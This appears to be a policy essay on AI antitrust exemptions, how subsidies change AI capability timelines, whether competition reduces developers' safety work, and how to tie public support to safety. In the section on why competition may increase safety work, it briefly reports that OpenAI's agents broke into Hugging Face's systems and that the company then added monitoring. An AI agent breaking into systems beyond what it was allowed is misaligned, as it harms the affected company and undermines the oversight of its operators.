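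In mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that those three companies and SpaceXAI had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, but even a failed suit could make company lawyers more cautious.

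Members of Congress had proposed an exemption before the accord. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed adding one to the annual defence bill in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill.

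The Schiff–Banks bill would protect companies that share information about serious risks, such as AI that helps build weapons or escapes human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, if the companies notify the Department of Justice first. The companies would have to prove that reducing those risks was their only substantial purpose. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

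The bill's text excludes price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts only from the protection for sharing information, not from the protection for joint delays, although a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff lists them among the conduct that the bill does not allow. Companies could not openly use a delay to fix prices, because that would not be a safety purpose, but they might agree on a delay that happened to protect the leader's sales. The notice to the department would be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn of it. Congress could close most of this gap by applying the same list to delays and requiring each delay to have an end date and a published summary.

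Critics doubt the companies' motives. The Trump administration has called their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze on research would stop followers from catching up with the leader's product. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

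Most of the specialists in the Chamber of Commerce's collection also oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies, which is easier to change than a statute. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and warnings. For joint delays, Just Security identifies a serious weakness in guidance, which is that it does not bind private plaintiffs or states. Just Security's contributors are not neutral, since they helped shape the Schiff–Banks bill, but the September lawsuit did come from the kind of plaintiff that guidance does not bind.

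Even a well-drafted exemption would only allow developers to slow down, not require them to. In Gan's model, a developer that promised to slow down would still gain by secretly speeding up. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that break antitrust law, so an exemption might help by letting developers sign enforceable contracts with penalties for cheating. Without penalties or a legal limit, developers would still have a commercial reason not to slow down.

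## Estimating how much sooner capabilities arrive

To weigh a tax break against a longer period of safety testing, an official has to estimate how much sooner the tax break would make AI capabilities arrive. The estimate takes several steps, each uncertain, so the result is usually a wide range.

### From money to months

Suppose a government subsidy for AI servers would lower the yearly cost of compute by 4 percent if chip prices stayed the same. The table shows the subsidy's effect at each step of the chain under three sets of assumptions.

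| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the help, as a share of the yearly cost of compute | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| What buyers keep after chip prices rise | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Added compute | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
| Added research compute at frontier developers | 0.25% | 3% | 16% |
| Time saved in Gan's 18-month race | 10 hours | 5 days | 25 days |

The high estimate is 60 times the low one, though none of the assumptions is extreme.

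The value of government support is the easiest link to estimate, though it still depends on whether the owner can use a tax deduction immediately and whether they pass the saving on to developers.

To estimate added compute, the table assumes that investment rises by 0.5, 1 or 2 percent for each 1 percent fall in cost, which is about the range found in studies of expensing. Those studies cover ordinary equipment, mostly in years when buyers could get as much as they wanted.

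How much research compute grows depends on how developers use the extra chips. In the middle case, they split the extra chips between research and other uses as they do their existing ones, so research compute grows by 3 percent, the same as total compute. In the high case, they put all the extra chips into research. If research normally takes half of a developer's compute, an 8 percent increase in total compute then increases research compute by 16 percent. In the low case, research gets only half its usual share of the extra chips.

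Companies spend roughly $560 billion a year on equipment for US data centres, and 3 percent of that is about $17 billion. If the five leading developers used half of this $17 billion of equipment and put 60 percent of their half into research, frontier research would gain about $5 billion of equipment.

### Working the formula

In Gan's model, developers have to complete a fixed amount of research, and they get through it faster as their research capacity grows. Capacity is the square root of research compute (an elasticity of 0.5). Because compute doubles every six months, capacity doubles every year. The arrival date follows in three steps:

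1. Without support, developers finish in 18 months. Over that time their capacity grows by a factor of 2^(18/12), or 2.83. The research they complete is proportional to the increase, 2.83 − 1 = 1.83.
2. Suppose support multiplies research compute by m from the first day. Capacity is then √m times as large throughout, so developers need only 1.83/√m of the original increase.
3. The new arrival date, T, therefore solves 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/√m.

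For 10 percent more compute, √m is 1.049 and the right-hand side is 2.74, so T is about 17.5 months.

| Extra research compute | Arrival, months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.8 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 14.4 | 3.6 |

The first two savings are small partly because the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so 3 percent more compute raises it by only 1.5 percent. They are also small because the build-out is so fast. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by 3 percent every eight days, so the subsidy gets developers the extra chips only about a week sooner. By the same reasoning, doubling a developer's compute would always save less than six months, however strongly progress depends on compute.

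That growth rate is plausible for at least one developer. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, and OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. If compute growth slowed to one doubling a year, 10 percent more compute would save about 0.7 months instead of 0.5.

The elasticity has a modest effect on the estimate. If we keep the 18 months and vary the elasticity from 0.25 to 1, the saving from 10 percent more compute ranges only from 0.3 to 0.7 months. Timing has a similar effect. If the extra 10 percent arrives nine months into the race, it saves about 0.3 months.

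These figures leave out rivals' reactions, because the formula assumes that every developer keeps half of its compute in research. At that level, moving one more percentage point of compute into research brings capabilities forward by 0.11 months. If a subsidy in one country led foreign developers to move ten points from customers to research, they would reach the same capabilities about a month sooner, which is twice the direct effect of giving them 10 percent more compute. A small, well-publicized subsidy could therefore speed up a race more than a larger one that rivals ignore.

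### When chip prices absorb the subsidy

A subsidy helps buyers only if sellers don't raise their prices by the full amount of the subsidy. Suppose buyers purchase 1 percent more chips for each 1 percent fall in what they pay, and chipmakers supply 3 percent more for each 1 percent rise in what they receive. A 4 percent subsidy then raises the price chipmakers receive by 1 percent. Buyers pay 3 percent less per chip and buy 3 percent more chips, as in the middle column of the first table.

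If chipmakers are short of factory space, they might supply only 0.25 percent more for each 1 percent rise in price. The same subsidy then raises chip prices by 3.2 percent, and buyers get only 0.8 percent more chips. If supply cannot grow at all, chipmakers keep the whole subsidy and nobody develops AI any faster.

Buyers who don't qualify for the subsidy still pay the higher price. A university that pays 3.2 percent more for its chips will probably buy fewer, so some of the compute subsidised buyers gain comes from other users. The same happens with electricity when subsidised data centres bid for more than the grid can quickly supply.

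Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute became about 30 percent more expensive within four months in early 2026, after a long period in which its price fell by about 30 percent a year. That increase is many times larger than most tax breaks. It suggests that supply was tight and demand was growing faster, in which case sellers would have captured much of any new subsidy to buyers. Sellers should capture less over several years, because higher profits give chipmakers a reason to build more factories.

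### How much of progress comes from compute

The chain also assumes that more compute makes AI advance faster. Better algorithms are the main alternative explanation for progress, and their contribution has long been large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a model to the same level of image recognition took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012.

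*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed the same, better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, which is equivalent to the compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold a year. But the estimates of this fall range from none to fiftyfold, because Ho and colleagues had to infer the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results differed between families.

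Their results provide a rough check on Gan's formula. On their scale, 10 percent more training compute adds 0.168 × ln(1.1), or 0.016 units of capability. The leading models gain 0.55 units a year, so they gain that much in about 0.35 months. The same calculation gives 0.1 months for 3 percent more compute and about one month for 30 percent. These estimates are around two-thirds of Gan's, and they come from benchmark results instead of a scenario. They are probably too low because they leave out the compute that researchers use to find better algorithms.

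More recently, people at Anthropic have attributed even more of the progress to algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also attributes much of the recent improvement to more efficient training, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that the largest Claude models could still have taken more, since Kaplan's figure covers only "most" of them.

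Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, even if the final training run is modest. The chain should therefore use all of a developer's research compute rather than the size of its largest training run.

Google DeepMind gave a different account of its progress in October 2026. According to Decrypt, it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Different factors may limit different companies, and each company has an interest in how outsiders see its progress.

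The effects of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A developer that never increased its compute would miss most of that gain, even though researchers would record it as algorithmic progress.

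A similar problem arises when AI speeds up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates advanced AI, examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

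METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues the figure is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas, and he thinks part of the acceleration should be attributed to this compute. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of research labour and compute stays the same, progress is 1.46 times as fast. If compute doubles too, progress is twice as fast.

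The exponent of 0.45 is close to Gan's 0.5, but it is another modelling assumption rather than a measurement. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pace of progress also changes too much for a fixed conversion from capability to months. When capability grows twice as fast, the same improvement represents half as many months of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

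For a country whose developers are behind, the more relevant rate is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that it falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. Even at the lower rate, a follower could match today's best models a year from now with about 6 percent of the compute. Public computing programmes may therefore do much more to help followers catch up with leaders than to make new capabilities arrive sooner.

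### Would the race run as fast without public support?

Private money is much larger than most public support.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lasting value of expensing on US data-centre equipment | About $13 billion a year |
| Virginia's sales-tax exemption | $1.9 billion a year |
| South Korea's planned frontier programme | $3.5 billion in total |
| Loans for the chips that Anthropic will lease | $34.5 billion in total |
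| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in August 2026 | $105 billion, annualised |
| Capital spending by five large US technology firms | Over $800 billion projected for 2026 |

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the US build-out to require about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. Companies with high share prices can also raise money by selling new shares. For example, a company worth $1 trillion can raise $10 billion by selling new shares worth 1 percent of its value.

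The best argument that the race would run at nearly the same speed is that removing the largest tax breaks would barely delay it. If Congress ended expensing and every state charged 6 percent sales tax on servers, the yearly cost of equipment would rise by about 9 percent. Companies would buy 6 percent less equipment by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, or 18 percent less by the high end of Zwick and Mahon's. If research compute immediately fell by the same percentage, Gan's formula gives a delay of 11 days to five weeks. Chip prices would probably fall too, which would shorten the delay.

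AI may also be starting to speed up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than compute or other inputs. If she is right, progress could keep accelerating even if governments stopped subsidising chips.

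The best counterargument is that developers cannot buy everything they need. They depend on governments for permits, public land and grid connections, which affect how fast compute can grow. In Gan's model, if compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the race would take about 22.5 months, four and a half months longer. No single permit reform would make that much difference, and developers could avoid some limits by generating their own power. But a policy that changes how fast compute grows could affect the race far more than one that cuts the price of compute by a few percent.

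Public money would also matter more if private money ran short. Credit has already become more expensive, and a fall in share prices would make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares too.

The race would probably run at nearly the same speed without the tax breaks. It is less clear whether it would without public help with power and sites, and that depends on how many finished data centres are waiting for a power connection.

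### Common errors

- **Adding up overlapping measures.** On a one-gigawatt campus, a sales-tax waiver of $1.62 billion and expensing worth $0.6 billion seem to total $2.2 billion. The owner gains only about $1.9 billion, because the waiver is worth about $1.3 billion after federal tax. Several agencies may also each take credit for the same data centre.
- **Treating announcements as outcomes.** A campus that a company announces for 2027 and opens in 2029 adds nothing to an 18-month race that begins today. The estimate should use the date when the chips start running.
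- **Ignoring higher chip and power prices.** An analyst who assumes that buyers keep the whole subsidy will overstate its effect most when chips are scarce, which is also when governments are most likely to offer one.
- **Using one country's figures for a world market.** If a country with a tenth of the world's AI compute buys 10 percent more, the world total rises by at most 1 percent. It may not rise at all if the chips would have gone to another country. A project that moves between states is the same error on a smaller scale.

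### Data that would improve the estimate

Researchers could use the 2026 state changes to measure how investment responds. They could track construction starts, chip deliveries and power connections before and after the changes in Arizona and Ohio, and compare them with Pennsylvania, which kept its exemption. In Ohio they should look only at new projects, since the change spares existing ones. They would also need to follow each company across state lines to avoid counting a move as a cancellation.

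Comparing contract prices for chips and cloud computing before and after a subsidy begins would show how much of the subsidy sellers keep. List prices are less useful because large buyers negotiate their own.

Developers hold most of the remaining data. If they regularly published figures on compute allocation, of the kind Anthropic has proposed, we could see whether extra chips go to research or to customers. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on them to publish how much compute they used to train each model, which they usually keep secret for competitive reasons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure had a competitive downside but thought the issue was too important for continued secrecy.

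A developer could also measure the effect of compute on research directly by giving randomly chosen teams 20 percent fewer chips for three months and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. If Gan's elasticity of 0.5 is right, the teams with fewer chips should progress about 11 percent more slowly. A much larger or smaller difference would change every estimate of how many months a subsidy saves.

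## Whether racing leads developers to spend less on safety

A subsidy that brings AI forward by only five days could still be dangerous if it led every developer to cut safety testing to keep up. Critics of public support for AI often assume that this happens, but their argument combines three separate claims:

- Public support makes capabilities arrive sooner. To test this, researchers would compare how much compute developers use, and how quickly they progress, with and without the support.
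- Rivalry makes developers hurry. The best evidence would come from comparing developers that have close rivals with similar developers that don't.
- Hurry reduces safety work. Researchers would need to see what happens to safety research and testing when a deadline moves for reasons unrelated to the model's dangers.

Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a developer in a hurry can hire more testers or drop a product feature without cutting its safety work. The evidence on rivalry and hurry is much better outside AI, where researchers can observe many races and measure the quality of the work.

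### Rushed science

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. The scores measure the quality of a team's work, not the importance of the protein.

Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were over 60 percent more likely to face a race with another team, and scientists finished them about two and a half months faster. The resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower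 in quality, which is enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

The quality gap might exist because promising proteins are harder to study, but adjusting for protein size reduced it by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, while other scientists publish more than 80 percent, so they have less reason to fear coming second. They spent longer on promising proteins than on others, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply. The difference between the two groups' results suggests that competition shortens work on promising proteins by over four months and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

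In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was very likely planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for the others, but they planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks. Scientists may be reluctant to admit to cutting corners, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. Still, the results suggest that time spent on a project should not be the only measure of care.

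Scientists rush even though losing a race hurts them less than we might expect. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners got more attention. A government that splits a contract among several AI developers may therefore reduce the pressure to hurry without removing it.

Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at roughly $120,000 each. This repeat work has cost billions of dollars since 1971. But society may not be able to repair the harm from an AI system that its developer failed to test properly.

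### Drug research and car inspections

Racing was harder to find in the drug industry. Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest*, used internal data on individual research programmes at ten major companies. If the winner took everything, each company should have spent more when its rivals did, and a rival's success should have left less for the others to discover. Companies' spending was only weakly correlated with their rivals' spending once the economists allowed for events that affected the whole industry. Companies' research was also more productive when their rivals' research went well, probably because they learned from each other.

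Cockburn and Henderson caution that these results do not rule out strategic behaviour, because it can produce many different spending patterns. They do show that intense racing is not inevitable when large companies pursue the same discoveries. AI developers, like drug companies, learn from one another, so the same could be true of AI development. But regulators make every drug company run clinical trials before it sells a drug, which limits how much safety a company can give up to get ahead, whereas AI developers mostly set their own tests.

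Car inspections are a closer match for a danger that falls on outsiders. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. A garage that passes a dirty car keeps a customer, while everybody nearby breathes the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities. Each extra facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. About 7 percent of cars normally fail, so even at the lower figure, one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

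Several comparisons suggest that competition caused this:

- Companies that inspected only their own fleets could not lose customers, and their pass rates did not rise when they had more neighbours.
- New garages, which had few loyal customers and often closed within two years, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones.
- From the 2001 model year, federal guidelines made the test harder to manipulate. For those cars, an extra rival made almost no difference.

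The result for newer cars is encouraging for AI policy because it suggests that a government can keep competition and remove much of its harm by using tests that companies cannot easily fake. Who does the testing also matters. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which credit ratings became more generous after a third agency entered the market, since the companies being rated pay for the ratings. The same problem could arise if AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* similarly reports that fiercer competition among carmakers led to more cheating on emissions.

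Competition also improves many things that customers notice. Bennett and colleagues list studies that found better delivery times, fuller shelves and better health outcomes. Its effect on AI safety probably depends on who would suffer from a failure. A hospital has good reason to leave a developer whose model makes medical mistakes, but much less reason to leave one whose model might help a stranger build a weapon.

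### What developers have changed

AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what safeguards they will use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records every change since 2023, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the main revision to its framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the clauses about competitors. The table lists the changes that might indicate weaker safety.

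| Date | Change | Did the company cite competition? | Did it cite public policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Yes | Only to say it would then press the US government to regulate |
| October 2024 | Anthropic can wait six months between full evaluations, up from three | No; it said the shorter gap left too little time to improve its tests | No |
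| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes | No |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | No; it said the dangers in question did not justify this protection | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause if it cannot make a model safe enough | Yes | Yes, but only slow regulation and a political focus on competitiveness |

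The companies don't mention a subsidy, a contract or a tax rule in any of these explanations. They may also not be giving their real reasons. Blaming competitors is convenient for a company that wants to do less on safety, and a company could equally give a technical reason to conceal competitive pressure.

OpenAI's clause allows the company to relax a requirement only if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause is evidence that the company expects competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it does not show that the company has weakened any.

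Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to ease its safety restrictions is the clearest case of a developer blaming competition for such a change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

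But Anthropic adds in the July 2026 version of the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for pressure it expected, not reporting that a competitor had already forced it to cut safety work. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. They already doubted that it would have paused. They also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

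Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade governments to act. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve, and a RAND report that Anthropic cites calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic published the new policy during a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, but its explanation does not mention that dispute.

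In its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay its own models if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has contained catastrophic risk. The delay would last until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead. A government regulator that verified every developer's safeguards could supply the evidence needed for the first promise.

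Testing times are harder to interpret than written commitments. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had days for work that once took months, and its sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors rather than public policy. OpenAI's framework describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with more frequent improvements to its models. A company that runs 1,000 automated tests overnight may do more testing in less time, but it may miss dangers that an expert would find only after weeks of use.

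Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on a wider review, which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This suggests that the weakening of written commitments goes beyond Anthropic and OpenAI, though a company can weaken a protocol and still spend more on safety.

### Why competition may increase safety work

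Failures can cost a developer far more than prevention. OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use. If that increase applies to only a third of OpenAI's research compute, the monitoring takes up about as large a share as all of Anthropic's safety work did in its one-week snapshot. OpenAI accepted the extra compute use in the middle of a race, but only after a serious incident.

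Companies also copy one another's safeguards. Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Some have also added filters like Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

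That condition about cost may explain much of the record. Anthropic says it could introduce its current safeguards at reasonable cost without waiting for others, but it withdrew its unilateral commitment when it considered safeguards that might be extremely expensive or impossible for one company. Competition may spread cheap safeguards and discourage expensive ones. If so, counting companies' published frameworks would give too favourable a picture.

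Some safety research also makes products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research and helped make ChatGPT useful. Developers would pay for such work even if they cared only about sales. Customers and insurers can also demand reliable products, though mainly to protect themselves.

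### Why nobody has tied a public policy to lower safety effort

No study has yet linked a named subsidy, contract or tax rule to lower safety effort at a frontier developer. The main obstacle is that developers do not regularly publish what they spend on safety. Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of research compute went to safety covers a single week, so it cannot show whether safety effort changed after a policy began. One developer might also count human feedback work as safety research while another counts it as product development.

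Even good figures could mislead, because a developer's safety share can fall while its safety work grows, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues. If a developer doubled its research compute after a tax cut and lowered its safety share from 6 to 5 percent, it would use about 67 percent more compute for safety.

There are also too few frontier developers for ordinary statistical tests. If one of five wins a large government contract and then makes the largest cut to its safety share, the probability of that happening by chance is still one in five. Researchers usually look for a probability below one in 20.

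Many policies also reach all developers at the same time. In July 2025, Congress let every US company deduct the cost of equipment immediately, so there is no similar American developer without the deduction to compare against. Comparing developers before and after the change is also hard, because revenue, chip supply and the models changed enormously in the following year.

A race makes the comparison even harder because developers react to one another. Suppose a contract leads its winner to cut the share of its spending that goes to safety by two percentage points, and a competitor cuts its own share by the same amount to keep up. A study comparing the two companies would find no effect, even though the contract had reduced safety work at both.

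New laws will provide some data. OpenAI has published a governance framework to meet requirements in California and the European Union, and Williams and Freund say that California's law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. These reports could help researchers track dangers and safeguards. To study spending, researchers would also need every developer to report monthly on the compute, staff and testing time it devotes to safety, using the same definitions as other developers.

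### An experiment that could measure the effect

A public computing programme could avoid most of these problems. Hundreds of teams may apply, and the operator can record how they use the machine and assign each team's terms by lottery.

Suppose 400 start-ups and university groups apply for computing time to build specialised models, such as tools for summarising medical records. The operator randomly divides them into four groups of 100.

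| Computing time now | Every team that meets a minimum standard gets 1,000 more chip-hours | Only the first of every four teams to meet the standard gets more, and it gets 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chip-hours | 100 teams | 100 teams |
| 2,000 chip-hours | 100 teams | 100 teams |

If every team meets the standard, both columns cost the programme the same amount, but teams in the right-hand column have to finish before their rivals. Each team would register its planned safety tests at the start, so it could not later relabel other work as safety testing. An independent laboratory would then check every finished model for dangerous mistakes and leaks of private data, using cases the teams had never seen.

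Comparing the rows would show whether extra compute makes teams finish sooner and whether they use any of it for safety. Comparing the columns would show whether a contest makes teams hurry, and whether they then run fewer safety tests or produce less safe models. If contest teams finished sooner but their models were just as safe, that would be good evidence against the claim that hurrying reduces safety.

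Each comparison is between two groups of 200 teams. At the usual statistical standards, this gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is smaller than the 0.4 that Hill and Stein attributed to competition among biologists.

Small teams building medical tools might behave differently from companies with billions of dollars at stake. To study frontier developers, researchers could borrow the approach of Bennett and colleagues, who compared cars on either side of a change in the rules. The Pentagon's 30-day delivery rule dates from January 2026, and the general rules for civilian agencies have no equivalent. If the Pentagon and civilian agencies recorded how long developers tested each version and how many serious faults appeared later, researchers could compare the same company's military and civilian deliveries before and after the change.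 This would reveal cuts in testing before delivery, but not in the company's own safety research.

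## Rewriting public support so that it pays for safety

A government can ask companies for more safety work in return for tax breaks and contracts, even without proof that this support has reduced such work. It needs to decide what to reward, who will check, when to pay and when to take the money back, because a company can collect most of a badly written incentive without changing what it does.

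### What customers already pay for

Public money adds most where customers are not already paying for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency loses business when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so it trains the model further itself or pays the provider for a safer one. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it keeps only part of the value its safety work creates for the agencies.

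Whom the government should subsidise depends on who does the safety training. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to have 100 units of training. If the provider supplies 40, the agency adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 60, the agency adds only 40, and the chatbot is no safer. When agencies do some of the training, the government should therefore subsidise them. It should subsidise the provider only when agencies do none.

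Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers have much less reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people, so public support for prevention is less likely to replace private spending.

### Spending, test results or processes

| What the government rewards | Main advantage | How a developer could collect without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
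| Spending on safety research | Supports early work whose results nobody can predict | Relabel existing work as safety research |
| Test results | Pays only for success | Train the model to pass the test |
| Processes, such as an outside audit before release | Can cover dangers for which no good test exists | Complete the paperwork and ignore the findings |

Rewarding safety test results can also encourage racing. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites studies showing that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general capability. A developer could then win a safety reward by building a more capable model. To avoid this, officials could compare each model's score with the scores of similarly capable models.

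Test results are a good basis for buying tools with a clearly defined job, such as detecting stolen model weights. Spending is a better basis for grants to universities. Support for frontier models is better based on the processes developers follow, because existing tests may not reveal the models' worst dangers.

### Who checks, and when the money moves

Some governments can test frontier models themselves. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the UK AI Security Institute examined Claude Mythos and within a week published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. In the US, America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that federal salaries reach at most around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay. An agency that cannot hire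 expert testers should set only conditions it can enforce without them.

Tax authorities can check invoices, but they can't easily judge whether an experiment made a model safer. A technical agency could certify the work before the tax authority pays. Frontier developers can wait until then to be paid, but university groups and small firms often need part of the money in advance.

Governments can also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose in *Racing to Safety*. Repayment alone may not deter cheating. If breaking a condition saves a developer $100 million and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding out, the developer must stand to lose more than $200 million if caught. If the support was worth only $120 million, the government needs to add a penalty of more than $80 million.

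*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives some theoretical support for combining choice with penalties. In its model of a short race, developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and those who sign and then break it face sanctions. This leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario the paper considers. A tax credit with a clawback has a similar structure, because only companies that claim the credit accept the duty attached to it.

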